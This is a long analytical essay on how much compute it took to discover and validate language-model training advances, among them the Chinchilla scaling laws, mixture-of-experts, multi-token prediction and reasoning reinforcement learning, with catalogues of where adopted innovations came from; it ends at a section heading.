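A few GPU-hours were enough to discover Muon, but several other advances took far more compute to demonstrate. The published experiments behind scaling laws, mixture-of-experts models and multi-token prediction would each occupy eight H100s for a year or more, at the 40% utilisation assumed throughout. Reinforcement learning needed less compute, but it worked best on strong models that had already taken a lot of compute to pre-train. Testing methods for training across thousands of GPUs takes few operations but requires many chips at once.

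### Two rules for dividing compute

A developer can use a fixed amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D operations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how prediction error depends on each of these quantities. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error followed smooth, predictable curves. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

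Developers duly built bigger models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they found which model had the lowest loss at each point along the training curves. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

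loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink with more parameters and more text. The first two methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49. The third gave 0.46, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-analyzed it and raised the exponent to 0.51. Model size and text should therefore grow at about the same rate.

This follows from the formula because, at the best split, making the model slightly larger and the text proportionally shorter leaves the loss unchanged, so α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β. If α and β are equal, the equation becomes (D ÷ N)^α = B ÷ A, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses α = 0.35 and B = 2.85 × A, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

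Suppose a developer finds that the best use of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP is to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. The developer then gets 4,800 times as much compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the budget DeepMind used for its Gopher model. The two rules lead to very different models at this larger budget.

| Rule | Growth in model size | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 4,800^0.73 = 487 | 487 billion | 197 billion |
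| Hoffmann | 4,800^0.5 = 69 | 69 billion | 1.39 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule for balancing model size and training data by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and took less compute to run. Epoch AI counts this shift toward smaller models trained on more data as one of the two largest scale-dependent gains of the period.

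Thinking of the question took almost no compute, but the tests and the validation took a lot. Barnett estimates that the experiments used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about a year on eight H100s. That total is too small to include Chinchilla itself, which would take another six years on the same hardware. Developers now often go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

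### Why small runs had given the wrong rule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate. Kaplan's group had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter training. The learning rate was still high at those points, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also suspected that Kaplan's models, many with under 100 million parameters, were too small to show a slight curve in the trend.

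*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. It first reproduced Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's group had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size, and then corrected one detail at a time.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
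| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size instead | 0.50 |

Leaving the last layer out of the count underestimates computation by about 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models. Kaplan's large batches also left the small models with only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate schedule, which was Hoffmann's explanation, mattered least.

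The final experiment took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, and tuning the optimizer took another 2.04 × 10^20. Eight H100s could do both in 31 hours. The resulting rule predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15%.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) got a similar result with much smaller models. Kaplan's parameter counts had excluded the table that turns tokens into vectors, which holds about 31% of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.4% in GPT-3. The counted size therefore grows faster than the true size. Using five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, Pearce and Song found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the table out. One set of these runs takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds on eight H100s.

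A small group could therefore have found the right rule, but these two groups already knew it. Porian and colleagues also tuned their optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, although their checks suggest the effect was small. In 2020, nobody knew that the length of a warm-up would mislead the developers of a 280-billion-parameter model. Larger runs reduce the effect of each of these errors, so DeepMind could avoid them without identifying them all.

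### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) has 256 experts in a layer, and each token uses eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

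The model chooses experts by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model picks the top two. It divides their scores by the sum, 1.5, to get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other GPUs have to wait for the one holding it. Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a correction to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the correction falls by 0.001 for an overloaded expert and rises by 0.001 for an underused one. If the second expert in the example stayed overloaded and the third underused,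 their adjusted scores would meet at 0.45 after 150 steps, and the third would then start to receive the token.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3 still scored higher on most tests, including 61.6% against 49.0% on a set of mathematics problems. The two companies used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design.

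Barnett estimates that the experiments behind DeepSeek's expert design took 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14 months on eight H100s. For the balancing method, most of the compute went to later tests. The experiments in its first paper took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, or ten days on the same hardware. DeepSeek then trained models of two sizes with and without the method, on 1.33 trillion tokens for the smaller size and 578 billion for the larger. Those four runs took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 66 times as much as the original experiments.

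The smaller models, which used 2.4 billion parameters per token, gained only 0.2 points on the mathematics test and 0.6 on a programming test. The larger ones, which used 20.9 billion, gained 2.4 and 6.1 points. An outside group could have invented the balancing method but would have struggled to show that it was worth using.

Clark and others had found in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrank as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Clark's team, like Kaplan's, trained every model on the same number of tokens and so may have underestimated the benefit.

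### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, the main body of the network feeds several output heads, each of which predicts a token further ahead, and training reduces the sum of their errors. After training, a developer can discard the extra heads or use them to draft tokens that the model checks in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80% to 90% of these drafts and so generates text 1.8 times as fast.

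Small experiments gave the wrong impression of multi-token prediction. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models of six sizes on computer code at Meta. The method made the smallest models, starting at 300 million parameters, worse at programming, but it helped a 13-billion-parameter model solve 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another. They think this "usefulness only at scale" is a likely reason researchers had overlooked the method. Their results on ordinary language were mixed. For example, predicting two tokens helped with mathematics after 200 billion tokens of training but not after 500 billion.

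DeepSeek ran its own tests before using the method, again at two sizes.

| Test | Small, standard | Small, multi-token | Large, standard | Large, multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 20.7% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.4% | 31.4% | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Error in predicting text (bits per byte) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

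The gain on HumanEval is about 15 of its 164 problems, and the larger model got slightly worse at general knowledge. Prediction error barely changed. Scaling-law experiments track this error because it can be measured precisely even in small models, so a group relying on them would have seen no benefit. The benefit appeared in harder tasks, which very small models mostly fail with or without the method.

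DeepSeek's four runs took 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP, or 21 months on eight H100s. Meta's experiments had already used more than twice as much compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company kept the method unchanged because DeepSeek-V3 had validated it, so the next model needed no further test of this kind.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that DPO simplified, began with small experiments. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. OpenAI applied the method to a 774-million-parameter language model two years later.

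OpenAI's InstructGPT, published by Long Ouyang and others in 2022, showed how valuable training on human feedback was for large models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.6% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

For InstructGPT, access to an expensive base model mattered more than the cost of the new training. Eight H100s could perform the new training's operations in 19 days, but an outside group with eight GPUs had neither enough memory for GPT-3 nor access to its weights. The same was true of the LoRA experiments on GPT-3.

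### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Smaller studies had already suggested this approach. In 2022, a group from Stanford and Google improved a 6-billion-parameter model by training it on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers.

DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, made a working recipe public. DeepSeek started from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and trained it with GRPO. GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

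advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

This is one reason the method needs a strong base model. Suppose the model makes a group of 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 81% of the groups contain at least one correct answer. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% do, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

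DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise its model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 16% to over 70%. A smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 47% with the same approach. Training the Qwen model instead on answers generated by DeepSeek's R1 model raised its score to 72.6%.

DeepSeek later reported that this post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about two years on eight GPUs. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute, including the base model, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

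University groups quickly reproduced parts of the result. TinyZero, a Berkeley project, spent under $30 training small Qwen models on a number puzzle. A 0.5-billion-parameter model only learned to guess, but models with 1.5 billion or more parameters learned to try possibilities and check their work. This confirmed that simple rewards could produce such behaviour on at least one puzzle, but couldn't show whether the training would keep improving a large model across many subjects.

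Results with Qwen were also hard to interpret. Researchers led by the University of Washington found in 2025 that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore seems to have come from skills acquired in pre-training, so a group that tested only Qwen could have credited a useless method with a large gain.

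*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, examined what happens in longer runs. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly six years on eight GPUs, with up to 100,000 in a single run. The researchers found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

Some design choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly a model approaches it. Suppose two methods start at zero and have a steepness of 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 30% and the second 14%. After 100,000, the second leads by 67% to 59%. A small group that compared only the early scores would choose the wrong method. It might avoid this mistake by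 fitting a full curve to each method's early scores, since the study also found that the early part of a stable run predicts the rest fairly well.

### Training across thousands of GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and a single machine would take decades to train them. Developers therefore split the work across GPUs, which can process different text, hold different parts of each matrix, or hold different layers. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue took negligible compute to develop, and most of those nine concern how to split this work.

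Splitting a model by layers is called pipeline parallelism. Each GPU processes a piece of the batch and passes the result to the next. With p groups of layers and m pieces, the first piece needs p steps to get through and the others follow one step apart, so the whole batch takes m + p − 1 steps. Each GPU works for only m of them:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight groups and eight pieces, the GPUs are idle 47% of the time. Using 64 pieces cuts this to 10%, but each piece is smaller and may use the chip less efficiently.

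Engineers can do these calculations without GPUs, but they need many GPUs to find out how a real network of machines behaves. A 2021 Nvidia study that combined several ways of splitting training across GPUs used hardware with the peak speed of about 485 H100s. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and spread the experts in each layer over eight machines. Links between machines were about four times slower than links within one, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four machines. This halves the worst-case traffic on the slower links. A group with a single eight-GPU machine would not encounter this problem, because its tokens would never leave the machine.

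Some of this work can be done without a large cluster. A company in Singapore improved pipeline parallelism in 2023 using hardware equivalent to about five H100s. One of the most demanding methods in the catalogue, which splits very long inputs across chips, came from academia. Its developers used the equivalent of about 400 H100s.

### Experiment budgets and the exchange of ideas

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Tests of just two of the model's many design choices, load balancing and multi-token prediction, used a total of about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the final pre-training run.

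To limit these costs, DeepSeek tests each technique extensively on small models, adjusts it briefly on large ones, and then combines everything in one full run, according to Zhao and colleagues. The intermediate tests of 8-bit arithmetic used models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Even this economical procedure included models far larger than a compute-poor group could train.

Companies with less compute can avoid some of this expense by copying. According to Epoch AI, several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Once other researchers know that something works, they have a better idea of where to look, even when the developer keeps the details secret.

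The companies with the most compute also get ideas from others. They read academic papers, can copy openly published models, and hire researchers from universities and smaller competitors. DeepSeek, a much smaller company than Meta, adopted multi-token prediction from it and made its own GRPO available to everyone. Epoch AI doubts that this exchange can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed the need to test.

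Developers can copy more directly by training on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did when it trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from R1. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability, and guesses that this approach could narrow a tenfold compute gap several times over. But it only helps developers catch up with a stronger model that someone has already trained.

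### Cheap precursors

Most of these advances had predecessors that used less compute. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, using networks tiny by modern standards. Gloeckle and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on predicting several tokens at once, and learning from human preferences worked on simulated robots before it worked on GPT-3. One interpretation is that large companies mostly supplied the compute to confirm and exploit ideas that other people already had, or could have had. Scaling laws fit this interpretation best, since Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla rule with little more than a day on eight modern GPUs.

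People pick out these precursors after learning which ideas succeeded. In 2020, multi-token prediction was one of many plausible changes to training, and tests on small models would have counted against it. A larger number of researchers with eight GPUs each might have proposed it sooner and then rejected it. More careful small experiments could have replaced much of the compute used to find scaling laws, but multi-token prediction had no benefit at the model sizes such groups could easily test.

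## Counts of where adopted innovations came from

Individual cases such as Muon and multi-token prediction can't show how often discoveries take little compute, because people pick the striking ones. A fairer approach is to trace all of a finished model's methods back to their origins. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, did this for the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI had published a narrower count of companies' innovations in 2023.

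### Barnett's catalogue

Both models build on earlier ones, so Barnett worked from reports on five models: three generations of Llama, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3. A method qualified if the developers had used it in pre-training or had cited it as the inspiration for something they used, regardless of how often other papers cited it. This gave 36 entries. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to add up the computation for every model trained in it, including those trained only for comparison. Some figures came directly from the researchers. Barnett also recorded the hardware's peak speed for the 23 entries whose papers gave it.

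Nine entries used a negligible number of operations. Barnett concludes that about half of the catalogue would fit within GPT-2's training compute, and that about half would run on hardware no faster than eight H100s. In the underlying data, 21 of the 36 entries used less than GPT-2's roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Of the 23 entries with hardware figures, 13 needed less than the combined peak speed of eight H100s, and another needed almost exactly that. The share across all 36 entries is probably lower, because nine of the 11 that used the most computation have no hardware figure.

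Twelve entries clearly pass both tests, and companies produced seven of them. The entries' compute requirements fall into two groups with a wide gap between them, so the exact thresholds matter less. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could perform the operations for each of 25 entries in about five weeks or less. The other 11 would each take between eight months and nearly four years.

Barnett marks five entries as used in both models: the Transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, rotary position embedding and ZeRO. Each took less than 10^20 FLOP, or nine hours on the same machine. They are also fairly old, so they had more time to spread.

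### The seven academic entries

Barnett labels 29 entries as industry and seven as academic. The table gives the academic entries' hardware as the number of H100s that would match its peak speed.

| Method | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Negligible | 0.005 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
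| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | 9.7 × 10^20 | 400 |
| Finishing training on high-quality data | 2024 | 1.25 × 10^23 | Not given |

A compute-poor group could have produced five of the seven innovations. Context parallelism needed too large a cluster, and the data-quality work took too much computation.

Warp specialization gives different jobs to different groups of GPU threads, as FlashAttention-3 does with softmax and matrix multiplication. It is much older than today's language models, and its developers were working on other scientific software.

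Byte-pair encoding splits text into tokens by starting with single letters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) gives the example of a text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" occur together nine times, so they merge first, and "es" then merges with "t". After five merges the vocabulary includes both "low" and "est", so a program can build "lowest", a word that never appeared in the text. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words and often looked up the rest in a dictionary. The new method was simpler and translated slightly better. Sennrich and colleagues had adapted it from a 1994 data compression algorithm.

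AdamW corrects how Adam applies weight decay. Programmers had been adding the decay to the gradient, which Adam then rescaled, so weights with large gradients shrank too little. AdamW subtracts the decay separately.

RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts a vector's average from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which turns (1, 7) into (−1, 1). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, here 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including those from DeepSeek. Barnett lists RMSNorm only under Llama 3, so the catalogue probably misses uses that developers didn't think worth citing.

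Rico Sennrich was first author on the byte-pair encoding paper and wrote RMSNorm with one other researcher, so he contributed to two of the seven academic entries.

### Cheap work inside companies

Rotary position embedding came from a Chinese company and took 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than RMSNorm. Attention by itself ignores token order, so a model needs another way to represent position. *GRR-CoCa* (2025) explains that this method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, using fixed rotations that involve no training. If one pair of numbers in each vector turns by 10 degrees per position, it turns by 30 degrees at position 3 and 50 degrees at position 5. The 20-degree difference is the same for positions 103 and 105, so the attention score reflects the distance between the tokens and not their absolute positions.

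The Transformer is the most important example. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) came from Google, but its experiments ran on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. In English-to-German translation, the smaller Transformer reached a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 27.3 after 12 hours of training. The best earlier system combined several models and scored 26.4 with 23 times as much computation. The larger Transformer scored 28.4 after three and a half days. A university group with one good machine could have run these experiments and would have seen at once that the design was better, at least for translation.

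Barnett's estimate for the Transformer, 4 × 10^19 FLOP, is less than twice the compute used to train the larger model alone. But Vaswani and colleagues credit their co-author Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". The estimate presumably leaves out most of those runs.

Later work on the design took far more compute. The experiments in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), which tested basic settings for English-to-Czech translation, took about four years of GPU time. That is around 50 times as long as training the larger Transformer, although the types of GPU differed. In 2019, other researchers ran an automated search for a better version of the Transformer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimates that the search would have taken 31 years on a machine with eight P100s. This assumes that every training step took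 as much compute as one for the full base model, so the estimate is too high if the search mostly used smaller models. The design it found is not among the 36 entries. This shows that spending more compute on a search doesn't guarantee a useful result. However, the search program tried variations without understanding them, so it is a poor guide to what AI agents could do today.

Epoch AI notes in a footnote that major innovations such as the Transformer may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that companies with a lot of compute developed them anyway. One explanation is that these companies also hire the strongest researchers. According to the same essay, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with more compute also tend to have more talented researchers, so counting innovations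 by employer can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent.

### Epoch AI's count of companies

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies' contributions in *Who is leading in AI?*, a study for Epoch AI. They took the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023, including Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA, and checked which innovations each used. They also counted post-training methods, which Barnett left out.

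The counts cover 26 innovations. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models adopted Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. On average, an innovation from any of the three companies was adopted by about four of the ten models, so Google had the most adoptions because it originated the most innovations.

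The study can't show how large academia's share was, because the results leave out innovations with only academic affiliations, such as the Adam optimizer. It also doesn't measure how much the innovations cost to develop, and several of Google's, including the Transformer, were cheap.

A few people were behind many of the 26 innovations on the list. Nine come from six papers that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, wrote alone or with others at Google. That number is somewhat inflated, because Cottier and colleagues count the Transformer paper three times, for the general design, one of its variants and its method of representing position. Such concentration is a problem for step 4 of the argument, which rests on the assumption that more searchers would have found more methods. If a few exceptional people find many of the methods, adding average researchers might achieve little.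 Automated researchers would then need to match the best people in the field, though once one did, developers could run many copies of it.

Decisions about which innovations to include and whom to credit affect both datasets. Cottier and colleagues credit LayerNorm to Google, but two of the paper's three authors listed only the University of Toronto as their affiliation, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, listed both Toronto and Google. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay because it dates back to statistical work from the 1940s. Removing one entry, the use of prompts to teach a model a task, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

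Barnett gives each entry one label, which hides collaborations. Byte-pair encoding counts as academic, although Sennrich's group did the research in cooperation with Samsung. LLM.int8(), a way to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic, counts as industry, although its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who did most of the work as a visitor at Meta. Epoch AI's data on AI models has a separate category for teams with at least 30% of their authors from academia and at least 30% from industry (Our World in Data, *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, 2026). Because Barnett lists only seven academic entries, relabelling two or three would change academia's share considerably, though not what the experiments cost.

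### Rising costs

Barnett finds that the computation behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding entries with negligible computation. Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The median computation, again excluding the negligible cases, would be 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s ten years. Most compute-poor groups could not produce a typical entry. The catalogue already shows a sharp change when its entries are grouped by date.

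| Published | Entries | Below GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 9 |
| 2023–2024 | 14 | 4 |

Some of this change comes from the way developers adopt methods. All eight entries from 2024 exceeded GPT-2's compute, and seven came from Meta or DeepSeek. A company can use its own invention immediately, but it may take a year or more to notice and test someone else's. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 entries for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own work, and two of those five are tests of methods that other companies invented. The most recent part of the trend therefore largely measures the compute a big developer uses to validate a method, while the earlier part measures the compute used to invent one.

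Muon is an example of this delay. Its contributors developed it with little compute in late 2024, too late for Llama 3 and probably too late for DeepSeek-V3. Repeating the count with models from 2026 would add Muon, and might add other methods from the same period that took little compute to develop.

Nobody appears to have published a count of where adopted innovations came from. As a spot check, we can look at *DeepSeek-V4*, which lists three main changes from DeepSeek-V3. Two came from DeepSeek itself: a new design for the connections that carry data past each layer, and a form of attention that compresses long texts. The third, the Muon optimizer, came from outside the company. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek has since refined Muon to process the query weights of each attention head separately instead of as one matrix. DeepSeek found that this worked better, as did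 the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Muon's adoption shows that large developers still use methods invented with little compute, but three changes to one company's model are far too few to estimate how often.

### Unequal benefits and missing models

A count gives all 36 entries equal weight, although their benefits differ enormously. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the methods whose gains didn't depend on scale improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and only a few approached or exceeded 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws on the same study to suggest that two changes, the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for most of the measured gain. Both came from companies, but only the Chinchilla rule required expensive experiments.

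Weighting by benefit would therefore make the academic entries look less important, but it would not show that large gains require large experiments. The weights would also depend on what the researchers measured. If they counted operations, for example, they would give no credit to FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing arithmetic.

Closed models are another gap, since their developers may use methods unknown to outsiders. In *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for signs of such methods in data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers consistently got more out of their compute than others, which suggests that a catalogue of two open models misses something. But at the frontier, higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. This result limits how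 large any one company's advantage could be, but not the total contribution of unpublished methods, because a secret shared by all the leading developers would not appear as a difference between them.

The catalogue also covers only pre-training. Including post-training would add DPO, which took little compute to develop, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which depended on a base model that took a lot of compute to train. Barnett describes the study as "some initial work", intended to find out whether legal limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. For that purpose, the compute used in the original experiments is a reasonable starting point. Judging whether automated researchers could speed up progress without more compute would also require counting the compute used in failed attempts.

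### How many papers lead to an adopted method

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, the number of AI publications a year rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to over 242,000 in 2023. Barnett's catalogue has six entries from 2023, about one for every 40,000 publications that year, and only one of the six is academic.

This ratio exaggerates how rare success is, because most AI papers have nothing to do with pre-training language models. Papers at leading conferences are a closer comparison. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes a WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, which implies about 20,000 submissions, and two other machine-learning conferences are broadly similar in size. If 5% of the accepted NeurIPS papers proposed ways to improve pre-training, that would be 250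 candidates a year from one conference, compared with six adoptions from all sources.

Most of the rejected candidates may have been good methods. A model normally uses one main optimizer, one way of representing position and one kind of normalization, so a good method can lose to a slightly better one. Failed attempts can also help other researchers. Sennrich's group knew that a parallel effort to build words from smaller units had brought no significant improvement, and found a version that did.

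Extra researchers also add less when their proposals compete for a few places. Suppose the benefits of proposed optimizers follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 100 proposals is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 proposals and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. Real benefits may have a longer tail, with a few ideas like the Transformer far ahead of the rest, which would make a larger search more valuable.

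The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell which proposal is best. Testing one candidate with 10^22 FLOP would take about five weeks on eight H100s. Testing 250 would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's final pre-training run. A thousand automated researchers who each produced one plausible method a month would generate 12,000 candidates a year, and testing them all this way would take as much compute as 36 of those pre-training runs. Developers would have to reject nearly all of the candidates using much smaller experiments.

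## Experiments on whether small-scale gains hold at larger scale

A developer can use small experiments to reject thousands of candidate methods only if those experiments predict how the methods will perform in large models. Several groups have tested whether they do by training models of different sizes with and without particular methods. The Transformer, the biggest improvement of the past decade, gives larger gains as compute grows. Many smaller reported improvements don't help when another team tries them, even in small models.

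### Taking a Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to explain an earlier statistical estimate that pre-training algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

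The largest gains from a single swap came from normalization and the choice of optimizer, each of which made training less than twice as efficient. Newer activation functions (the non-linear step in each feed-forward block) and rotary position embedding helped less, and the learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older type of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the gains overlapped. Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better data included, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

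The group then tested whether the gains grow with compute. The older network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language before the Transformer, which reads text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and an early-style Transformer with four older components. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and each design had its own tuned learning rates. The best results for each design fit a simple curve:

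loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove.

| Design | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have similar exponents, so the newer components lower the loss without changing the slope much. The LSTM improves more slowly as compute grows.

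### How a difference in slope becomes a large gain

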